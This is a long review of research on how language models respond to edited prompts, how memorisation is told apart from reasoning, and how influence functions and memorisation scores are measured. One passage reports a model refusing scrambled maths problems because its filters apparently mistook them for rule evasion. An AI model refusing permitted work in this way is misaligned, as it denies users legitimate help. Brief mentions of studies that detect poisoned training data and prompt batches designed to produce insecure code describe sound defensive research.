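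Han and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the two runs began to differ. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the values at each earlier layer, and noted the first layer where the most likely token differed between the prompts. In Mistral, this was layer 9.1 on average for flipped problems and 11.6 for the rest, and the other two models showed the same pattern. But an early split only weakly predicts a flip. Even their best predictor, which measures how often the difference grows from one layer to the next, ranks a random flipped problem above a random stable one 68% of the time for Mistral, where guessing would give 50%.

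The patching results and a further test define the three failure types. A failure pattern is localised if patching corrects more than half of the cases. If patching corrects fewer than 10%, the type depends on which part of one layer corrects more failures when switched off. The pattern is distributed if that part is attention, and entangled if it is the fully connected part.

Llama differs greatly from the other two models, but the distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" is much less secure. In Mistral, switching off attention corrected 27 of 60 failures and switching off the fully connected part corrected 21. In Qwen, the figures were 24 and 29. Differences of five or six problems could easily be due to chance. Switching off a single part also corrected nearly half of Qwen's failures although patching corrected none, which complicates the idea that such failures have no local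 cause. Switching off part of a layer is a crude change, though, and some fragile answers may have become correct by luck.

Han and colleagues tested the failure types by trying to repair the models. Their most successful method, called steering, adds the average difference between the original and edited runs to the model's internal values. As they predicted, it worked best on Llama. But they had just one model for each failure type, and the models also differ in training data and other details, so the failure type may not explain the result.

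Even in Llama, steering corrected only 12.2% of failures, whereas patching had corrected 72% of the sample. Patching copies values from a successful run on the same problem, which no practical repair can do. It can show that a failure passes through a particular place in the network without providing a general way to fix it.

Patching also depends on the particular pair of prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses sets of paraphrases instead. It computes gradients inside the model for each paraphrase, looks for patterns the gradients share, and ranks the model's components by how much they contribute to those patterns. The result is a list of candidates, and an experimenter would still have to intervene on them to test whether the model's answer depends on them.

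## Do changed prompts separate memory from reasoning?

Changing a prompt can show that a language model is not simply repeating a stored answer, but it seldom shows how the model reached the correct one. A model that solves a published problem may have worked out the answer, or the problem and its solution may have been in its training data. Researchers edit the problem to try to tell which happened. The results are hard to interpret, partly because researchers disagree about whether a model should be more or less sensitive to edits when it has memorised the problem.

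### What recall and reasoning predict

A made-up problem might read, "Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and uses 5. How many are left?" The answer is 19. A meaning-preserving edit might reorder the sentence, which leaves the answer unchanged, while a meaning-altering edit might change 4 boxes to 3, which makes the answer 13.

| Edit | Reasoning predicts | Recall predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving | 19 | 19 if the model still recognises the problem, otherwise probably a wrong answer |
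| Meaning-altering | 13 | 19 |

Neither rewording a problem nor changing its numbers is enough on its own to separate memory from reasoning. A model may answer the reworded problem correctly because it recognised it, or fail because the wording is awkward, even if it can reason. If the model answers 13 after the numbers change, it didn't just repeat the original answer of 19, but it may have memorised the method (multiply, then subtract) and filled in the new numbers. An answer of 19 suggests recall, though the model may only have overlooked the edit, and any other wrong answer provides little evidence either way.

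*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests both edits on school maths problems in 11 languages, with three open models derived from DeepSeek-R1. It uses only problems that a model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, because recall is most plausible for those problems. The table gives the largest model's results in English, again counting an answer if it appeared in any of ten attempts.

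| Edit and answer counted | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One number changed, old answer | 32% | 20% |
| Reworded, correct answer | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorise to some extent but largely recompute their answers. The old-answer figures probably overstate recall, since about 10% of the number changes didn't change the correct answer. But these figures don't count correct new answers, so a model that guessed wildly would also score low. The model's failure on 19% of the reworded problems is weak evidence of memorisation. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten on average has only a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten new attempts, even with the same wording.

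### Are memorised items more sensitive?

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, assume that they are. By their Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis, a small change to memorised material makes performance collapse suddenly, whereas performance on material the model understands declines gradually. They tested this on models that write and analyse computer code. Their program works as follows:

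1. Make five altered versions of a prompt, from mildest to strongest. If the prompt is in English, paraphrase it. If it is code, rename more and more of the variables.
2. Ask the model for three answers to each version and to the original, and average the scores at each level.
3. Subtract each level's average from that of the level before.
4. Report the largest drop as the sensitivity.

Suppose the scores for one problem are 1.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and those for another are 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Both sets of scores fall by 0.8 in total, but the first problem has a sensitivity of 0.8 and the second only 0.2.

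Djiré and colleagues applied this to eight open models and 19 benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems. The table gives their main results.

| Task | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Writing code, most models and benchmarks | below 0.4 |
| Writing code, StarCoder on the APPS benchmark | about 0.8 |
| Writing tests for code | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing bugs in Defects4J | 0.2–0.4 |
| Repairing bugs in other benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
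| Finding security flaws in CVEFixes | below 0.1 |
| Finding security flaws in other benchmarks | 0.4–0.8 |
| Summarising code | below 0.3 |

Researchers had long suspected that Defects4J and CVEFixes had leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that models generalise from such data instead of memorising it.

They concede, however, that high sensitivity may reflect missing knowledge. A model that barely understands a task may manage the original wording and fail on any other. That could explain the high sensitivity scores for writing tests, which they describe as the harder task. StarCoder's result on APPS looks like better evidence of memorisation, because its training data included APPS. But the training data also included CodeContest, and among the code-writing benchmarks, StarCoder's sensitivity stood out only on APPS.

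Low scores are no easier to read. Djiré and colleagues suggest that a model may have seen the problems in Defects4J and CVEFixes so often, in so many copies, that it can recognise them through the noise. In that case heavy memorisation would produce *low* sensitivity. A model that called every program vulnerable would also have a sensitivity of zero. Without knowing what was in the training data, nobody can tell from the score alone which explanation is right. (Retraining without an example, which the next section covers, measures memorisation more directly.)

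### Altered maths problems

GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known test of this kind, used 100 school maths problems and 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. It reported consistent drops in accuracy across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The 5,000 questions were 50 variants of each of 100 problems, and because variants of the same problem are not independent, they provide much less information than 5,000 separate problems would. The variants also had larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For Phi-2, one of the other models, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program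 to do the arithmetic. A test with only 100 original problems could miss a modest drop, so the other 12 models may not have been fully robust. All 20 models are also fairly small and now old.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested much stronger models and kept the numbers in the problems the same. They rewrote problems from the AIME, an American school competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, inserting "not not" before adjectives, or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. If a rewrite needed decoding, they included the rule in the prompt. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

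Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Counting only correct answers would make Claude look about as fragile as a model with 7 billion parameters.

Many of the other failures seem to be failures to decode the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text snaked across the grid row by row, and 65% when it snaked column by column, though the mathematics was identical. High scores don't rule out recall either, because a model that decodes the text recovers the original problem and can then recall the answer if it has memorised it.

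Good averages can hide large drops on single problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition problem on which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording. The challenge's makers chose such cases to show that edits can disrupt strong models, so they don't indicate how often this happens.

An edit can change a problem's meaning without making the arithmetic harder. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a program that hides one number in a problem, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. Ana's problem would become "Ana buys some boxes of 6 eggs, uses 5 and has 19 left. How many boxes did she buy?" The numbers are no larger than before, and a model that still answered 19 would be recalling the original answer. More advanced problems require an expert, so a graph theorist rewrote nine problems for *GTBench* (2026) and worked out new answers.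 With only nine problems, each extra mistake lowers a model's score by 11 percentage points.

### Invented names and dates

Familiarity with a subject may help a model even if it has never seen the question. To test this, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*MemoReason*, 2026) prepared 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme. They replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones that kept the logic intact. For example, if the numbers of injured and dead added up to the total casualties in the original, the invented numbers had to do the same.

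All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all question types, the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these reasoning questions repeated the original fact, such as a fact about Apollo given as an answer about the invented programme. One might expect more such answers if the models had been reciting facts. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the failures.

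This conclusion doesn't extend to the original articles, because a prompt without familiar names is unlikely to make a model recall Apollo. The model could have answered questions about the real programme from memory and then failed in some other way on the invented one. Two other results fit this explanation. Accuracy was lowest when about half of the details were replaced and partly recovered as more were replaced, perhaps because the remaining familiar names had prompted recall of facts that conflicted with the text. And when the replacements left the correct answer unchanged, only three of the nine models did significantly worse, so unfamiliar names do not simply make the text harder to read.

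A small drop is not always a good sign, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.4 points but scored only 76.9% on the invented versions. More reasoning did not remove the effect in GPT-OSS-20B. The drop was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Removing the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested the prediction that memorised test items are *less* sensitive to damage, the opposite of what Djiré and colleagues predicted. They reasoned that a model may recognise a memorised item even from fragments.

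Their main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The researchers damaged the sentences, for instance by removing every noun. The premise "The committee approved the budget on Monday" would become "The approved the on", and the hypothesis "The committee did not approve the budget" would become "The did not approve the". A reader can no longer tell who approved what, but the word "not" still hints at a contradiction.

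Such hints are common in MNLI, a widely used benchmark for which paid annotators wrote the hypotheses. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the hypothesis, not the premise, was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. ANLI, a later benchmark, has fewer hints because its annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. The same kind of classifier scored only 42% to 43% on ANLI.

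To compare models with different starting accuracies, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − c) / (accuracy on intact text − c),

where c is the accuracy of guessing, here 33.3%. A model that loses nothing has an R of 100, and one that falls to chance has an R of 0. RoBERTa, an older network that they trained on MNLI, scored 87.8% on intact text and had an R of 72. This implies an accuracy without nouns of about 33.3 + 0.72 × (87.8 − 33.3) = 72.5%. The measured figure was 72.8%, and the difference comes from rounding R. Dividing 72.8 by 87.8 would give 83%, but by that measure even a model that had fallen to pure guessing would keep 38%.

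The table gives R for the eight language models. The last four columns cover new items written for the study, some in MNLI's style and others without its usual hints.

| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New with hints, no nouns | New without hints, no nouns | New with hints, only nouns and verbs | New without hints, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
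| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

Every system kept more on MNLI than on ANLI, but the gap was only 5 points for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. The other systems, including RoBERTa, kept 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI, with gaps of 13 to 54 points. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

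### Answer bias

Damaged text can also push a model towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the intact MNLI items and to 87% of the items after their nouns were removed. Its raw accuracy therefore fell further than its ability to tell the items apart.

A made-up example shows how this happens. The model gives each answer a score for each of three items and chooses the highest.

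| Correct answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 4 | 1 |

"Neutral" gets the highest score on every item, so the model is right on one item in three, no better than guessing. But each answer's own highest score is on the item where it is correct. Subtracting each column's average changes the first row to 1, −1 and −1, so the model's answer becomes "entailment", and the other two rows come out right as well. This correction, called centring, doesn't use the correct answers, but it could make the model less accurate if one answer really were much more common than the others.

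By raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI without nouns, but after centring it keeps 49%. Most of the apparent difference between it and a model such as GPT-4o, which keeps 56%, therefore comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference for one answer.

The correction requires the model's scores, which Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 do not provide. Grok departs from the pattern because it kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Perhaps reasoning helps it use the remaining words, but without the correction, raw scoring may have distorted both figures. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task and advise caution. They also write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but their table gives 36% and 23% for Mistral Large 3, so Grok stands out somewhat less than they suggest.

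### Exposure or hints?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might do well on its damaged items because they have memorised them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- **Hidden words.** They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. Once they excluded words that it could copy from the other sentence, it recovered them about as often for ANLI as for MNLI.
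- **Rare words.** They checked whether the models found the least likely words in an item less surprising than expected. OLMo 3 32B did so most for two of the three parts of ANLI, which use passages from Wikipedia.
- **Exact copies.** They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model, for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 72% and 71% of the premises in those two parts of ANLI, but only 21% of the premises in MNLI.

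If exposure to the text made models robust, they should have done better on ANLI. The researchers also compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they had not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. However, a premise is only part of a test item, and the search found too few hypotheses to repeat the comparison for them. The search would also have missed paraphrased copies.

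The new items avoid this difficulty because no model can have seen them. The researchers took sentences added to Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and used two other language models to write hypotheses for them. Volunteers labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels matched the intended answer. This left 368 items: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 without its usual hints, and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of the same article.

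Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the items with hints (50–75%) than on those without (37–57%). Memorisation cannot explain this. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models they tested. The models then kept 42–59% on the items with hints and 62–74% on the others. Reliance on small words would explain this reversal, but if the items without hints were just more fragile because of their longer hypotheses, the order would have stayed the same.

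The agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because all eight were tested on the same few hundred items. The result shows that hints are enough to make a model robust, but memory could still play a part on MNLI itself. There, the OLMo models and Qwen3.8-27B lost less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, as expected if they use the same hints as the classifier. But GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on those items than on the rest when the nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis cannot explain this and do not rule out that the commercial models have memorised some of MNLI.

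A model that relies on hints when text is damaged doesn't necessarily need them when the text is intact. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the new items without hints when no text was missing.

The researchers found another source of robustness in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. When they removed the passages, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance at separating questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". A classifier given only the words of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, and the researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. The models most likely already had enough medical knowledge to answer without the evidence.

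## What does removing a training example reveal?

An example's leave-one-out influence is the change in a network's output after retraining without that example. If a network gives the right answer for an example only when that example was in its training data, it could not have derived the answer from the other examples.

Small influences are also informative, because if no single example matters much, a network should do about as well on new data as on its training data. Researchers have turned this idea into a theorem, but it is usually uninformative about deep networks. They have also found ways to estimate influence without retraining, but these often measure something different from the effect of removing an example and retraining.

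### Stability and the generalisation gap

In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) say that a learning algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most β. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

This limits the generalisation gap, measured here as the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Let S be a random training set, z one of its examples, and z′ a new example from the same source. Let S′ be the training set with z′ in place of z, and write ℓ(S, z) for the loss on z after training on S. The proof takes three steps:

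1. The expected training loss is the average of ℓ(S, z). Since z and z′ come from the same source, swapping them leaves the average unchanged, so it also equals the average of ℓ(S′, z′).
2. The expected loss on new data is the average of ℓ(S, z′), because z′ is not in S.
3. The expected gap is therefore the average of ℓ(S, z′) − ℓ(S′, z′). The two training sets differ in one example, so this is at most 2β.

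For example, suppose a learner is given n numbers between 0 and 1 and predicts their mean, and its loss is the distance from the mean to the number being predicted. Replacing one of the n numbers moves the mean by at most 1/n, so the expected gap between training and test loss is at most 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 numbers. A learner that stores its training examples and guesses on everything else has no such guarantee, because removing an example changes its answer on that example from the stored one to a guess. A stable learner can still be inaccurate, as is a network that labels every image a cat.

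The proof covers only the average over training sets. For a single training set, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

2β + (4nβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where M is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 examples, M = 1, δ = 5% and β = 1/10,000, this is about 0.06. With β = 0.01 it is about 4.9, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1, even though the expected gap is then at most 0.02. The bound therefore needs β to shrink about as fast as 1/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that this happens for several methods that penalise complicated functions, including support vector machines.

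### Why the bound is loose for deep networks

A single β has to cover every possible training set, including sets with random labels. Large networks can fit random labels perfectly, but with ten classes they then classify only 10% of new examples correctly. Because of this 90-point gap in accuracy, no valid bound based on β can be below 90 points, even when the labels are correct. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) criticizes uniform stability more generally for ignoring where the data come from.

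Bousquet and Elisseeff say that their method does not suit learners that simply minimise the training error, which is close to what most networks do. They also note that if the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, β can only be 0 or 1. They avoid this by using a loss that changes gradually with the learner's score.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derived a bound for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, in which each step uses one randomly chosen example or a small batch. They imagine two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same random order, on datasets that differ in one example. The two networks are identical until training reaches that example. After that, each step can move them further apart. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, the effect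 of replacing one example is at most a constant times

T^(q/(q + 1)) / n,

where T is the total number of steps. The number q grows with the step size and with how sharply the loss curves.

Ignoring the constant, the bound for 100 passes through 50,000 examples is about 0.04 if q is 1, but about 21 if q is 9. The bound supports the idea that shorter training helps a network generalise, but for a sharply curved loss it doesn't show how large the generalisation gap will be. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) similarly argues that classical stability bounds can be vacuous for networks that fit their training data exactly.

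One could replace the worst case with an average. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) defines an "on-average" stability, which is the average in step 3 above and so equals the expected gap exactly. But measuring it requires new labelled examples, and with those one could estimate the gap directly.

### Memorisation scores

The same comparison works for one example at a time. The theorist Vitaly Feldman defined an example's memorisation score as the probability that a network classifies it correctly when the training set includes it, minus the probability when only that example is left out. Both probabilities are over random training runs. If networks trained on a picture classify it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 15% of the time, its score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. An easy picture that networks classify correctly 99% of the time either way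 has a score of 0.

The average of these scores over the training set roughly equals the generalisation gap in accuracy, because an example left out of training is new to the network. For instance, a network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.24, and the individual scores show which training examples account for that gap.

Calculating them directly would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a cheaper way:

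1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times (4,000 times for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet).
3. For each training example, compare the networks that saw it with those that did not.

With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on any given example and 1,200 are not, so the same networks can be used to score every example. They can also be used to measure how each training image affects each test image. However, the scores describe training on 70% of the data, where an example has fewer others like it than in the full dataset.

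Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Training on images that the networks could fit only by memorising had therefore improved their test accuracy.

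Feldman and Zhang then looked for strong pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
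| As a share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend strongly on only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in CIFAR-100's strong pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 paired test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the 888 images accounted for nearly all of that drop.

Retraining only the last layer was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found 38 CIFAR-100 images with scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer did not remove its effect.

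### Why memorising rare cases can help

Feldman attributes memorisation to the long tail of rare cases in real data. Suppose a training set of 5,000 images includes 100 that resemble nothing else in it. Seventy are correctly labelled, each of a different rare kind that makes up 0.02% of new images. The other 30 are mislabelled and unlike any new image. Memorising all 100 can raise accuracy on new data by up to 70 × 0.02 = 1.4 percentage points. A network cannot memorise only the useful 70, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 30.

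Training accuracy rises by 2 points in this example, so the gap grows by 0.6 points even though the network has improved. A more stable learner would have a smaller gap but perform worse. It would lose accuracy mainly on rare kinds of input. Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation can disproportionately harm groups that are under-represented in the data.

The strong pairs fit this theory well, since most of their test images depend on a single training image. But some of the benefit comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. These made up less than 20% of the pairs, and most of the others showed similar but separate scenes. The experiments also removed the rare images altogether. Keeping them in the training set but preventing the network from fitting them exactly would have tested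 the theory more directly.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a method from statistics, use the finished network to estimate the effect of removing a training example. The method calculates how the best parameters would change if the example had slightly less weight in training, then extrapolates linearly to full removal.

Let θ be the network's parameters, J(θ) its average loss over N training examples, and L(θ) its loss on the example to be removed. Training on all N examples gives parameters θ* that minimise J.

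1. Reduce the example's weight by ε, so that training minimises J(θ) − εL(θ). Setting ε = 1/N removes the example completely.
2. At the new minimum the slope is zero, so the gradient of J equals ε times the gradient of L. (A gradient is the list of derivatives with respect to the parameters.)
3. At θ* the gradient of J is zero. If the parameters move a short distance Δ, it becomes approximately HΔ, where H is the table of J's second derivatives, called the Hessian.
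4. Therefore HΔ ≈ εg, where g is the gradient of L at θ*. Solving for Δ and setting ε = 1/N gives

Δ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ g.

To estimate the change in some output of the network, one multiplies Δ by the gradient of that output.

Removing 10 from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the method and its error. Their mean, 4, is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)². The second derivative of this average is H = 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The estimated change in the mean from removing 10 is therefore ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

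The estimate is too small because it treats the curvature as fixed, while removing a number also removes its share of the curvature. The exact change for a reduction of ε is −6ε/(1 − ε), and the influence function keeps only the first-order term, −6ε. With ε = 0.25, the estimate falls short by a quarter of the true change. With ε = 0.01, the exact change is −0.0606 and the estimate is −0.06, so this source of error hardly matters for a large dataset.

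### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian accounts for the other training examples. Removing one example moves the parameters only a little in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because even a small move there would make the fit to the rest of the data much worse. The same gradient moves the parameters much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

A model with 67 million parameters has a Hessian with about 4.5 quadrillion entries, and the work needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Researchers therefore use approximations. One estimates the Hessian from a random sample of the training data, but *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (Koh, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports that small samples give inconsistent results. Another, K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian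 from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this replaces about 350 billion numbers with 1.2 million.

A network's Hessian may also have no inverse. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the formula divides by zero. The loss can even curve downwards if training stopped early. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related table that never gives downward curvature, and to add a small number λ to each entry on its diagonal. Adding λ is called damping. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, these changes make the formula usable but also change what it estimates.

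### What the estimates really measure

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified five reasons why influence functions disagree with retraining:

- **Starting point.** Retraining normally starts from random parameters, but the formula describes a small move from the finished ones. A network has many good solutions, and the two routes can end at different ones.
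- **Damping.** Adding λ has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving away from their current values.
- **Unfinished training.** Developers often stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training then changes the network for reasons that have nothing to do with the missing example.
- **Straight-line approximation.** This is the error in the example of the mean.
- **Approximate arithmetic.** Programs solve for H⁻¹g only roughly.

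Across the tasks that Bae and colleagues tried, the first three caused most of the disagreement. These are not errors of calculation. They define a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. It is the change in parameters that minimises

(average change in predictions) − ε × (loss on the example) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the old parameters).

The first term measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from the finished network's predictions. For squared error, it is the average squared difference between them. Retraining shows what the network would have been like without the example. The proximal Bregman response describes how the finished network would change if it did worse on that example while changing as little else as possible. Without damping, both give −2 for the mean of four numbers, but they usually differ for neural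 networks.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the measured ones. The table gives the correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retrained from the beginning | Retrained from the finished network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
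| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 examples, the individual correlations with retraining are uncertain, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Agreement on the order of the examples was weaker for some networks, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet. The effect of removing one example may also be small compared with chance differences between training runs. If so, no method could predict the result of a single retraining.

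Bae and colleagues argue that the response is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which do not require knowing what retraining would do. It is weaker evidence for claims about a model's training history, such as the claim that the model would never have learned a fact without a particular document.

### Influence in language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to large language models. It used a refined version of K-FAC to estimate the proximal Bregman response instead of the effect of retraining. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, according to *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026). To save computation, Grosse and colleagues first selected candidate texts partly by the words they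 shared with the prompt. Such a filter can miss influential texts that make the same point in different words. Even so, the influential texts for larger models tended to share fewer words with the prompt.

Nobody could retrain models of that size to check each result, but some uses don't need such a check. Quinzan and colleagues estimate how far a model's parameters would have to move to fit the code it has just written, and use unusually large moves to detect batches of prompts designed to produce insecure code. Their score only has to separate contaminated batches from clean ones. In their best results, it ranked a contaminated batch above a clean one 98% of the time at moderate to high levels of contamination. Finding out which texts a model learned something from requires stronger evidence, which several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to provide.

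### Variation between training runs

An example's estimated influence can depend on when it appears in training. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on some of MNIST in two orders that differed only in the positions of two pictures of the same class. One picture's influence score was high when it came early and much lower when it came later. The examples rated most influential also varied across repeated runs with three common estimation methods.

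Averaging an example's effect over runs, as Feldman and Zhang did, gives a stable number but can hide how much the effect varies between runs. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point, but only in 10% of runs. Both have an average effect of 0.1 points. A developer who retrains once will probably gain more by removing the first. One who trains 20 networks and keeps the best has an 88% chance of getting the 1-point gain at least once, so removing the second is better.

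Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily one could tell from the results whether a network trained with or without the example. They express this as μ, the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations. If μ is 0, one can only guess, and if it is 1, the best possible guess is right about 69% of the time. Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so their program estimates it from the steps of a single run. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the program could detect training examples planted to change the model's opinions.

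### Testing influence by removing groups

A group of examples can have an effect large enough to stand out from chance variation between runs. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this to test influence scores for 15 points of English grammar. They trained five small language models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. Each test compared the probabilities a model assigned to two nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical. For example, "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her" is grammatical, but the same sentence ending in "herself" is not.

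For each point of grammar, they

1. estimated how much every training sentence supported the model's preference for the grammatical versions;
2. set aside sentences that contained the construction itself, which they call direct evidence;
3. removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training data;
4. trained a new model from the same starting parameters and tested it on sentence pairs that they had not used to calculate the scores.

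For comparison, they removed random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words. They trained 270 models with data removed in total. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones did, for all 15 points of grammar and in all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but on any other by 0.3.

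This is good evidence that the scores pick out sentences that matter as a group. It doesn't show that each score is accurate, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that the scores predict how large the loss will be. The largest losses generally came from grammar that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the original models were right only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a further fall may reflect the test sentences more than knowledge of grammar.

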